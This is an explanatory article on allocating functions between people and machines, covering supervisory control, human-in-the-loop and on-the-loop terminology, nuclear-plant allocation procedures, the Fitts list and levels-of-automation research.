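# Fixed division of tasks between people and machines, and human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control

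## What it means to divide work between people and machines

Function allocation means deciding, when designing a system, whether people, machines or both will perform each of its functions. Designers of aircraft, power stations, weapons and medical equipment have long had to make this decision, and so does anyone who now gives a job to an AI system and keeps a person involved. It is part of human factors, the study of how well people and equipment work together.

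A function is something a system must do to reach its goals, such as keeping a car at a steady speed, stated without specifying who or what does it. A task is the activity by which a particular person or machine carries out a function. A driver keeps the speed steady by checking the speedometer and pressing the pedal, while a cruise control measures the speed and adjusts the throttle. These are different tasks that serve the same function. A designer who writes the function as "the driver presses the pedal" has already assigned it to the driver without considering the alternatives.

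Suppose the car has cruise control and no other driving aid. The driver steers for the whole journey. This is a static allocation, which designers fix in advance and which stays the same during operation. Control of the speed passes to the car when the driver switches on the cruise control and returns to the driver when he or she brakes. This is a dynamic allocation, which can change during operation. Researchers call it adaptable when the person makes the change, as with cruise control, and adaptive when the machine does, as it would if the car took over the speed after detecting that the driver had dozed off. Even in a dynamic allocation, designers must decide beforehand which tasks can be transferred and what triggers the transfer.

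### Supervisory control

A driver using cruise control still has to choose a speed, watch whether the car keeps to it, and take over when traffic slows. Engineers call this supervisory control, a concept that Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, did much to define. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) reported the conclusions of nine experts who had met at a workshop the year before. The report describes three stages in the history of human factors. After the Second World War, specialists worked mainly on displays and controls. Next they studied person and machine together as one control system. Computers brought a third stage, in which a person "nominally directs and oversees" a process that a computer controls. The workshop's members admitted that they were still beginners at designing for this kind of control.

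In the strict sense of supervisory control, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it. The computer itself closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (motors, valves and other parts that act on the world) and the surroundings. Cruise control is an example. A broader sense also includes a computer that condenses raw data into a display, or turns a short command into many detailed actions, without reacting to what happens next. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that a supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, and so may not know whether it is responding to events or carrying out a stored sequence.

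The term "supervisory control" comes from the supervision of staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff are, the less the manager has to get involved. A person supervising a machine works in a repeating cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments go on all the time, while lessons feed back into plans only at long intervals. In a version of the list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), diagnosing problems is a separate step before intervening.

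Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming as the doors close automatically and presses a button to reopen them. In larger systems, one person may oversee many machines through one computer and cannot be aware of everything that is happening. In both cases the person acts intermittently, and the work depends more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination.

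### In, on and out of the loop

A control loop has three steps: sense, decide and act. A sensor takes a reading, a controller works out a response, and an actuator carries it out. The sensor then reads the result, and the sequence repeats. If a car with cruise control set to 100 km/h slows to 97 on a hill, the cruise control opens the throttle, measures the speed again and eases off as it recovers. An ordinary toaster has no such loop because it heats for the set time whatever happens to the bread.

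A human is in the loop when the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, such as an approval. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by default and the person can stop, change or override it. A human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene while the machine acts. A driver using ordinary cruise control is on the loop for speed. If the car proposed each change of speed and waited for the driver to press a button, the driver would be in the loop. Everybody is out of the loop when an airbag fires within milliseconds of a crash. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a position over the loop, for a person who sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate.

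The person on the loop is the supervisor, in a narrower sense than Sheridan's, whose supervisor also plans the work and instructs the computer.

All these definitions depend on what one includes in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which also slows the car for obstacles ahead. If the loop covers only speed and distance, the driver who monitors the system is on the loop. If it also covers steering, or the decision to switch the system on and off, the same driver is in the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the Department of Defense should stop judging AI in these terms. That seems more drastic than the example requires, since one can name the decision and say that the driver is on the loop for speed and in the loop for steering. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms but define them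 by what the person's contribution causes, as in the definitions above.

### How "human in the loop" came to mean several things

Control engineers were using the phrase "human in the loop" by February 1965. A report for NASA that month, *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (Pedelty, 1965, quoted in DiNapoli), divided control systems into closed-loop systems "without a human in the loop" and systems that contained one. The phrase was meant almost literally, since the person was one component of the control system.

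In human-in-the-loop simulation, the person is a trainee or a test subject. *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation*, a page from the simulation society ACM SIGSIM, treats the term as another name for simulation-based training, such as learning to fly in a flight simulator. Designers can use the same method to see how people would perform with a proposed system. *Update Of The DoD M&S Glossary*, on the US defence department's vocabulary, contrasts such simulations with scientific and process models in which no human intervenes. The person in the simulation may be working very hard, but their actions affect only a simulated system.

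In research on aviation and other automated systems, being in the loop also came to mean being informed. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the control loop from the information loop, in which a colleague keeps someone informed who does not normally have to act. According to the paper, the human factors researchers Endsley and Kiris were referring mainly to the information loop when they wrote about poor "out-of-the-loop" performance in 1995. A pilot can therefore be on the control loop, with a switch that disconnects the autopilot, while being out of the information loop because they have lost track of what the autopilot is doing.

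Military writers turned the phrase "in the loop" into a scale of human involvement. In the *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, the US Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the loop was the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The Air Force expected computers to complete this cycle in micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. It also expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions.

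Three years later, *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and set out the division that many later writers repeat. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input or interaction. The report described this division as common. It counted a human-on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make much difference. Two days after the report, the US defence department issued a directive that used its own terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pointed out that the directive's "autonomous" weapons included those under human supervision.

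In machine learning, developers who use the phrase "human in the loop" typically treat people as labellers of data or sources of expert knowledge, according to Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*. In active learning, for example, a program picks out the examples it classifies with least certainty and sends them to a person for labelling. The AI still makes the decisions, and the person guiding it may never see the finished system at work. Natarajan and colleagues propose the name "AI-in-the-loop" for cases where a person decides with the AI's help, such as when a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee. The AI flags the diabetes, and the physician either changes the prescription or keeps it because the pain matters more. Human Rights Watch, writing about military systems, uses "human in the loop" in almost the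 opposite sense from machine-learning developers, to mean a person whose command the machine needs.

These meanings now overlap in AI agents, programs that carry out work in many steps with little direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that an agent's user has to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with weapons, while developers may use the same person's responses to train further models. Companies also use "human in the loop" loosely. In March 2025 Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found the phrase applied to people who prompt a chatbot, people who check its finished work, and people who take over at key moments, as when OpenAI's agent Operator handed control back so that the user could type in a password or payment details. Stanford HAI's glossary entry, *What is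 Human-in-the-Loop?*, applies the term to any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention as part of its operation, a definition that covers nearly all of these uses.

The meaning of "human on the loop" has also changed. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses the term only for the supervision of low-risk systems, which leaves no name for a supervised weapon. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) expands the loop to cover a system's whole life, from requirements to governance.

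Wilson and colleagues think the vagueness of "human in the loop" serves people with something to sell. They call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and add that most decision systems contain no loop, since the outcome does not normally flow back to the sources of the data. They are right that these systems are not loops, but the important question for a designer is still whether a decision takes effect only after a person has contributed or takes effect unless a person steps in. That question applies to a loan decision as well as to a throttle.

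From here on, "in the loop" and "on the loop" refer only to what people do while the system is running, a limit that Baum and Laux also set. People who label training data or write requirements also shape a system, but that work does not count as being in or on the loop.

### Terms for the state of the person

A person can hold the right position and still be unable to do the job. Researchers have several terms for what the job requires, and Mitchell and colleagues apply them to people who oversee AI agents.

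Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a driver with situation awareness knows that the lorry ahead is braking and that the gap will close in a few seconds. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes people slow or poor at taking over from automation.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows that the advice is wrong, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. Complacency means checking a machine less when it has usually been right. It can begin while the machine is still right, so it may do no visible harm for a long time.

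### The order of the decisions

A designer first lists the functions, then makes an initial allocation of them between people and machines. The traditional aid for this is the Fitts list of 1951, an inventory of what people do better and what machines do better. Next, the designer sets the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, counting both the stages it covers and its authority at each. DiNapoli notes, for example, that the adaptive cruise control Mitsubishi introduced in 1992 only warned of objects ahead, whereas many later systems slow the car themselves.

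People have to do whatever the machine does not, so the designer has to check that they can. The designer then chooses between approval and supervision for each decision. Approval requires an approval step, where the machine stops and waits for a person to accept, change or reject its proposal. Under supervision, the supervisor needs a way to notice trouble and intervene in time. The designer also decides whether any function may pass between people and machines during operation, and when to review the allocation, since one that suits today's AI model may not suit its successor. The designer then tests the whole arrangement with the people who will run it. Legal requirements can narrow the options at any point, so it helps to know them early.

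The designer may have to revise the first allocation after seeing what job it leaves for the person. For example, if the person would spend eight hours in front of a screen on which nothing happens, improving the display may not help.

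## Listing the functions and making a first allocation

Nuclear engineers have written some of the most detailed instructions for making a first allocation. In *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) set out a procedure for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. They thought designers neglected the subject. By their figures, human error caused about half of the accidents that released radiation, yet less than 10% of plant design work went into the human role.

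In outline, designers state the system's goals and break them down into functions. They ask whether machines must do everything and whether they are able to. They then allocate the remaining functions between people and machines, record their reasons, and repeat the process whenever the design changes.

A steam generator tube rupture is a good test case. In a pressurised-water reactor, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thin tubes inside large vessels called steam generators. The tubes heat the clean water around them, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean water and may escape with the steam. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...* (2025), a literature review by NRC staff, describes this accident as an example in which an automatic system shuts down the reactor, operators follow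 written procedures to seal off the leaking generator, and the natural circulation of water carries heat away from the fuel.

### From goals to functions

The *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NRC, 2012) gives a nuclear plant two goals: to protect the public from accidents and to generate power. Designers break each goal down into high-level functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the reactor and containing radioactive material. They then break each function down into the processes and systems that could achieve it, and continue until they reach single valves, pieces of software or human actions.

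For each high-level function, the designers write down its purpose and the signs that it is needed, available, operating, succeeding and ready to stop. They can describe a reading as "high" or "low" at this stage and leave exact values for later. In the tube rupture, containing radioactive material is one high-level function, and radiation in the steam from one generator would be a sign that it is needed.

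Pulliam and colleagues ask designers to list the states a plant can be in, including breakdowns, and the transitions between them. A designer who thought only about normal operation would miss functions such as "seal off a leaking steam generator". After listing the states, designers work out what each part of the plant has to do in each one. The turbine, for example, has a function while the plant is producing power but none after shutdown.

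How finely to divide the functions is partly a matter of choice, so two teams may divide the same plant's functions differently. Pulliam and colleagues advise splitting a function if it is too large to handle or if its parts seem to need different treatment. "Respond to a tube rupture" meets both conditions, so it is more useful to split it into stopping the nuclear reaction, finding the leaking generator, sealing it off, feeding water to the other generators and cooling the fuel.

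### Two questions about the whole system

Before allocating these functions one by one, designers can ask whether to automate the whole system. Dickerson's (2026) NRC slides, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms...*, present this decision as a flow chart. Designers first ask whether safety requires complete automation. If it does, they ask whether complete automation is achievable. If it is, they make the system autonomous. If not, they automate every function they can, and people do the rest.

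If safety does not require complete automation, the designers work out which functions people must perform. They can then automate all the remaining functions, only those that machines do best, or none.

The NRC's reviewers found very few situations in which both answers are yes. The answers can change with the technology. Operators are essential to the tube rupture response described above, but the reviewers note that many advanced reactors may be able to stay safe without any human action.

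The chart leaves a designer to choose between three very different policies with no way to decide. The 1983 procedure goes further because the designer answers similar questions about each function separately.

### Allocating one function at a time

In the procedure of Pulliam and colleagues, a small team considers each function in turn. Its chair, the "senior allocator", should be an experienced engineering psychologist or the equivalent, and should belong to neither the engineering team nor the human factors team. Condensed from 19 steps, the team's work runs as follows:

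1. **Must a machine do it?** The answer is yes if the conditions would harm a person, if the work demands speed or analysis beyond human ability, or if law or safety policy requires automation. The team then checks that engineers can build a reliable machine in time and at a reasonable cost.
2. **Must a person do it?** The answer is yes if a law or labour agreement says so, if the function is a basic policy decision such as turning the plant on or off, or if automation is not feasible. The team then checks that a person can do the work.
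3. **How well would each do it?** The team breaks the function down into activities such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and controlling, and estimates how well people and machines would perform the critical ones.
4. **Is one clearly better?** If so, that one gets the whole function.
5. **Should they share it?** A machine might collect and display the readings, for example, while a person decides what to do.
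6. **What do the operators need to do?** The crew are present and paid anyway, so the team gives them suitable tasks that are neither demeaning nor too difficult. It may also take tasks back from the machine if operators need them to keep track of the plant.
7. **What else matters?** The team settles any remaining functions by cost, consistency with earlier designs, available technology, or the preferences of the crew, managers and designers.

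If neither a person nor a machine can perform a function, the team divides it, redefines it or asks the engineers for another solution.

The team should need only a few minutes for each function, and it accepts its best first judgement. The chair makes the final decision, even against the majority, and records the reasons and any important disagreement. In the next, stricter round, the team asks whether people can meet the demands of each function, whether the costs are acceptable, whether training and staffing are adequate, whether operators will know enough about the state of the plant, and whether the job will satisfy them. Functions that fail go back for redesign.

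In the tube rupture, the first question is enough to assign stopping the nuclear reaction to a machine, because the reaction may have to be stopped very quickly. The NRC gives a similar example. If a pump failure requires action within seconds, designers should probably automate the action, because operators are unlikely to notice the failure and respond in time. In the NRC staff's review, the reactor's protection system trips the reactor (shuts it down) in response to sensor readings. If the protection system fails, an operator trips the reactor by hand.

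It is less clear whether people or machines should seal off the leaking generator. The operators stop its main water supply, close the main steam valve and several drains, and redirect the emergency water supply to the other generators. Written procedures specify all of these actions, so the reviewers suggest that automation could take them over while the operators concentrate on harder decisions. The sixth question gives a reason for caution, because operators have to follow what is happening to the plant when they close the valves themselves and may lose track if they only watch a computer do it.

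Natural circulation helps cool the fuel. Hot water rises and cooler water sinks, which keeps water moving past the fuel without a pump or an operator. The reviewers put "allocated" in quotation marks when they assign this job to natural circulation. The circulating water must give up its heat somewhere, which is one reason the intact generators still need water. People must also maintain the equipment, and the reviewers warn that a valve left closed after maintenance could impair the circulation.

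Pulliam and colleagues point out that if operators cannot fully control an automatic safety system, its designers have in effect made the decision for them. Giving a function to the machine can therefore mean that a person made the decision years earlier, without knowing the details of the accident.

Pulliam and colleagues show how to record an allocation, using the example of heating, cooling and ventilating a building next to the reactor. The entry lists the equipment and plant states involved, what needs controlling, and what the equipment and the operator each do. For instance, thermostats control the normal heating and cooling, while an operator resets the dampers to contain a radiation leak. The designers also record why they chose this division and what they rejected, to help engineers who modify the plant later. The NRC expects a plant's owners to keep the analysis up to date until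 they decommission the plant.

### Price's matrix

To answer the third and fourth questions, the team compares people with machines. For this comparison, Pulliam and colleagues drew a chart that later writers associate with Price, the report's second author. Its horizontal axis shows human performance from unsatisfactory to excellent, and its vertical axis shows machine performance on the same scale. Each function is a point on the chart, and the region it falls in suggests an allocation.

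| Expected performance | Region | Suggested allocation |
|---|---|---|
| People unacceptable, machines acceptable | Uh | Machine |
| Machines unacceptable, people acceptable | Ua | Person |
| Both unacceptable | Uah | Redesign the function, or include it only as a last resort |
| Both acceptable, machines much better | Pa | Machine, unless something else overrides this |
| Both acceptable, people much better | Ph | Person, unless something else overrides this |
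| Both acceptable, little difference | Pha | Decide by cost, workers' preferences or experience with proven designs |

(U stands for unacceptable, P for preferred, h for human and a for automation.)

The second axis is needed because machines are not necessarily good at what people do badly, although this is often assumed. Pulliam and colleagues observed that people and machines can both sort objects by size very well at low speed, and that neither is well suited to weighing many competing values. They added that piloting an aircraft in the early days of flying would have fallen in the corner where both perform badly.

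The axes of the matrix have no numbers. Each axis combines many qualities, which the team has to estimate for a system that does not exist yet. Two teams could therefore put the same function in different regions, and there would be no way to tell from the matrix which team was right.

The tube rupture also shows that the matrix covers only the main responsibility for a function, so designers have to work out the backup separately. Tripping the reactor belongs in region Uh if people are too slow, yet the operator is the backup for this function. Both can be true because some failures leave more time than others. The NRC asks designers to consider people's duties to monitor automatic functions, detect failures and take over when necessary.

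Natural circulation has no obvious place on the chart. Dickerson labels an additional area "Region 7" for functions that automation must perform, and says designers can either leave such functions out of the allocation or include everything that the automation or the plant itself must do. Including them seems safer, since operators need to know what is cooling the fuel even when they cannot control it.

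### Rival rules for choosing

The 1983 procedure combines several rules that can conflict. One is to compare the abilities of people and machines and give each function to whichever performs it better. Another is to automate everything possible and leave people with the rest. This second rule is simple to apply, but the remaining tasks may not form a coherent job, which critics call the leftover problem.

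Cost is a third basis for allocating functions. Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues explain in *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (2022) that existing US nuclear plants are under pressure to reduce their operating and maintenance costs, and that digital controls could save labour. But cost can also favour people. If a plant must employ a crew for emergencies, giving them another task may cost less than building a machine to do it.

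Finally, a law or a moral principle may reserve a function for people. Human Rights Watch's opposition to fully autonomous weapons is partly based on this idea. In the NRC's review, nearly all the papers that discussed function allocation and keeping humans in the loop said that only a person should decide in high-risk settings. Some of them gave a different reason, which was that machines lacked the necessary judgement. As AI improves, evidence that a machine decides well can undermine the argument about judgement, but it leaves open whether a person ought to take responsibility anyway.

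The rules lead to different allocations for the valves in the tube rupture. If software can close them more reliably, both a comparison of abilities and a policy of automating whatever one can would assign the task to software. Allocating by cost might assign it to operators in an old plant, where new equipment is expensive, and to software in a new one. A rule that reserves important decisions for people might require an operator to order the isolation but allow software to carry it out.

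Pulliam and colleagues resolve such conflicts by applying the rules in order. Legal and safety requirements come first, then ability, and cost mostly comes last. But cost also matters earlier, because an unreasonably expensive machine counts as infeasible. A team under financial pressure could use that test to decide almost any allocation at the start, so it should record which costs it considered unreasonable and why.

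### The Fitts list

The comparison of human and machine abilities goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the report and wrote it with nine colleagues. It contains the 11 statements that later writers called the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

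The table below paraphrases the statements, which Kovesdi and colleagues reproduce, and compares them with the position in late 2026.

| Ability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **People were better at:** | |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Overtaken, mostly by ordinary instruments |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Overtaken by AI in many tasks, including much image and speech recognition |
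| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Partly overtaken; AI agents can change their plans when a step fails, mainly in work on a computer |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Overtaken in breadth, though AI models sometimes make up facts |
| Reasoning inductively | Overtaken in many tasks; machine learning draws general patterns from examples |
| Exercising judgement | Disputed, partly because people disagree about what good judgement is |
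| **Machines were better at:** | |
| Responding quickly and applying great force precisely | Still true |
| Performing repetitive, routine tasks | True of conventional machines; a language model may answer the same question differently each time |
| Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely | True of ordinary computer memory; removing one thing that an AI model has learned is hard |
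| Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Still true, especially of conventional software |
| Doing many different things at once | Still true |

AI has therefore overtaken people in much of what is covered by three of the six statements about human strengths: perceiving patterns, recalling facts and reasoning inductively. The claim about induction is the most outdated. Fitts and his colleagues wrote that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could reason inductively, but induction is now the basis of most AI.

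The list of machine abilities is also out of date, though less obviously. In 1951 machines were fast and consistent, and could erase stored information on command. A designer who replaces conventional software with a language model gains flexibility but may lose some of that consistency. Machines no longer form one category, so a designer has to compare a person with the particular system available.

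Dickerson applies the old method to programming with AI. The AI writes and improves code, finds syntax errors and draws on the internet for possible approaches. The person chooses the overall strategy, evaluates the code and its outputs, finds ways to verify them and interprets the results. In late 2026, AI agents also test their own code and choose between approaches, so differences in ability now explain less of this division. A person may still need to check the results because he or she is responsible for them.

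The list dated, and in the 1951 report Fitts and his colleagues had warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. They recognised that cost, technical feasibility, training and the upkeep of skills affect an allocation. They doubted that people could successfully monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down, and they wanted operators to have active work. In 1962 Fitts wrote that he had fallen into the trap of making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

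### Whether people and machines are comparable

Nehemiah Jordan, a psychologist, made a more basic objection in 1963. Jordan accepted the facts in the various versions of the list but rejected the comparison between people and machines. Jordan argued that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible, so a designer should ask how they can complement each other. If the two were comparable, Jordan reasoned, engineers could eventually build a machine that did better than the person, and the designer would remove the person.

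Fitts had noticed much the same problem a year earlier. He reasoned that if psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, engineers should in principle be able to build a machine to perform it as well or better. This seemed to leave people with only the tasks that nobody could describe exactly. With machine learning, a task no longer has to be described exactly before a machine can do it. Developers can train a system to recognise faces from examples, without first working out how people do it.

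But Jordan's point about complementarity still holds, because a good division of work depends on more than how well each side does its part. Pulliam and colleagues give an example that resembles the early stage of a tube rupture. An automatic device keeps the water in part of the cooling system at a set level. When a small leak begins, the device replaces the lost water from the reserves. The operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds, and may then try to add water from reserves that are already empty. The device has worked as designed and the operator's response is sensible given what he or she knows, so the failure lies in the lack of communication between them.

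Pulliam and colleagues took a position between Fitts and Jordan. They argued that designers can compare people and machines as they would any two components, but only up to a point. In their view, even when both could do a task equally well, people must keep ultimate control of what they build and must know what the machine is doing when it has control. Other critics go further than Jordan and reject the idea that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the work. They call this idea the substitution myth.

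Robert Fuld, a human factors specialist, concluded in 2000 that function allocation is a useful theory but not a practical method. The 1983 report partly supports him. It found almost no numerical data on how well people perform mental tasks and doubted that any algorithm could handle all the variables. It relied on expert judgement and called the problem "intractable". Nearly 40 years later, Kovesdi and colleagues found few published examples of anyone in the US applying such a method to a real system.

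A 1997 review by Older and colleagues found that practitioners who used an allocation method most often used the Fitts list or a variant of it. This shows people find the list usable, though they may use it because it is simple rather than because it leads to good designs.

The list's defenders accept the first half of Fuld's verdict. They see the list as a scientific theory meant to explain which functions designers automate, not to tell designers what to do. They judge it by the standards for other theories, such as plausibility, simplicity and how widely it applies, and it does quite well. In most automated systems, machines collect data and make routine adjustments while people diagnose problems and plan. More elaborate models can be more precise, but they tend to cover narrower problems, such as when a car should show its driver a message. The defenders add that theories of complementarity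 often don't specify whether to automate a particular function.

This is a reasonable defence of the list as a description of past designs. It is less useful for a new design, because the fact that designers usually automate a task does not show that they should. With AI, the general rule that designers automate what machines do better may still hold, even though several of the 11 statements do not. But the rule cannot be used to predict anything about a new AI system until someone has measured what that system can do.

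### A real control-room upgrade

Kovesdi and colleagues, most of them at Idaho National Laboratory, tried out function allocation during a safety system upgrade at a US nuclear plant with a boiling-water reactor. This type of reactor makes steam in the reactor vessel, so it has no steam generator tubes to rupture. The plant's owner wanted digital systems to replace old analogue equipment, including the equipment that shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling.

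When the researchers began, the project already had an allocation of functions, and the owner had settled the scope of the upgrade and selected a supplier. The team's job was to review the reasons for moving certain functions between people and machines. Kovesdi and colleagues criticise the older guidance for assuming that designers are starting a new plant. They note that in an existing plant, suppliers offer equipment that engineers can configure in only a limited number of ways.

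The team first picked out the tasks that the upgrade would change. It prioritized actions that mattered in the plant's safety analyses and ranked the others by difficulty, importance and frequency. Experts in the plant's operation then combined the tasks into realistic scenarios, since operators rarely perform a task in isolation.

Licensed operators worked through the scenarios in the plant's training simulator, using the existing controls. Human factors engineers timed them and looked for difficulties, such as floods of alarms, repeated trips across the control room and long waits for colleagues elsewhere in the plant. Afterwards the operators rated their workload and situation awareness, and the researchers asked them which tasks they wanted automated and why.

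The workshop led the researchers and the supplier to revise an assumption about how the crew worked. The researchers mainly knew pressurised-water reactors, where operators typically carry out procedures one step at a time. A supervisor gives an order, an operator repeats it, and the supervisor confirms it before the operator acts. The researchers and the supplier had expected the same here and had planned to organise the new displays to match.

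Comparing the abilities of people and machines would not have revealed the mistake, because the mistake concerned how crew members worked with one another. Someone adding AI to an existing job can apply this lesson by writing down how people and software divide the work now, and then watching them do it, before proposing a new division. Kovesdi and colleagues' report describes the process but does not show whether the new allocation worked better than the old one, because they left out the results specific to the plant and wrote before the team had tested the finished design.

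## Choosing how much to automate at each stage of a task

Few functions are assigned entirely to a person or a machine, because most involve several activities, some better suited to people and others to machines. To seal off a leaking steam generator, for example, a person or machine must read the radiation monitors, work out which generator is leaking, decide to isolate it and close the valves. Software can check the monitors continuously, but an operator may be better at deciding what to do when two readings conflict.

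Sharing a function also keeps people involved. Mica Endsley and David Kaber note in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) that designers traditionally gave each task to either a person or a machine. Researchers later became interested in intermediate arrangements as a way to reduce the out-of-the-loop problem.

### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, gives the list in roughly this form:

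| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
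| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the computer reports its actions. The scale therefore mixes who produces the options, who permits the action and who hears about it afterwards. A navigation app that displays three routes and switches to the fastest unless the driver objects is at levels 3 and 6 at once.

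The scale also leaves out how the computer gets and interprets its information. Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* that a single scale cannot describe a system that analyses data automatically but leaves every action to a person.

### The four stages

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages and proposed choosing a level of automation for each. The stages follow a simple model of how people process information, in which they acquire it, analyse it, make a decision and carry it out. Filtering or sorting readings belongs to the first stage, and combining them into a diagnosis or a forecast belongs to the second. The levels at different stages are largely independent, so a doctor can still choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis.

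The four settings together make up a system's profile. Here is one for an imaginary AI that checks chest scans for lung cancer:

| Stage | What the software does | What people do | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Retrieves the new scan and lines it up with the patient's earlier ones | Operate the scanner | High |
| Analysing it | Marks suspicious spots, measures their growth and estimates the chance of cancer | Look at the scan and check the marks | High |
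| Selecting a decision | Suggests a biopsy, another scan or no follow-up | A radiologist chooses | Low (level 4) |
| Carrying it out | Drafts the report | The radiologist edits and signs it, and staff book the appointment | Low |

Suppose the hospital now lets the software send an all-clear whenever it estimates that the chance of cancer is below some threshold. The software's analysis is unchanged, but for these patients it now also decides and acts. A buyer who asked only about the AI's accuracy would not notice the difference.

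The stage an activity belongs to is not always obvious. If software sorts a list of scans so long that the radiologist reaches the last ones three weeks later, the sorting is in effect a decision that those patients can wait, even though it looks like handling information. It is safer to classify an activity by what happens to the patient than by what the software's makers call it.

One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it has more authority at the same stage, if it also covers a later stage, or both. This definition ranks many systems, but not all. For example, there is no agreed way to rank an AI that makes a complete diagnosis but recommends no treatment against one that suggests a few treatments for a diagnosis the doctor has made.

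### The cost when automation fails

More automation tends to help while it works, but when it fails, the person may be worse off than with less automation. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues looked for the effect in 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated, then ranked the results, counting any two as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated how well the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 to +1, and averaged the figures across experiments.

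| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Routine performance is how well the person and the automation did together while the automation worked. After a breakdown, participants had to do the task by hand. The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. The fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

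The team then picked out six experiments in which the automation moved from analysing information to helping choose the action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The team suggested that people keep track of the situation when they choose the action themselves but not when they are handed a decision. It concluded that if taking over by hand is a serious concern, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

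Designers often repeat this advice, but the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, two of the meta-analysis's four authors, had helped run both. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some separate support. In that experiment, a computer found and identified a target, and the pilot either kept the decision to release the weapon or left it to the computer. Pilots who kept the decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task, which suggests they were more alert but does not show how they would have coped with a breakdown.

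The rankings also discard a lot of information, because a small experiment that misses a real effect counts as a tie, and a large effect counts the same as a slight one. In all the breakdowns, the automation stopped and participants knew they had to take over. An AI that reads scans is more likely to fail by giving a wrong answer that looks like its other answers. The meta-analysis counts following bad advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, but its figures for breakdowns do not cover cases where the automation gives bad advice.

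### Professionals in a realistic simulator

In 14 of the 18 experiments the participants were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how nuclear operators work with automation, thought this a serious weakness. Their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reviewed the other four. With more automation, pilots did better in one experiment, military staff did worse in another, and there was no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, a test of air traffic controllers, measured how people coped after a breakdown, and the degree of automation made no difference to them.

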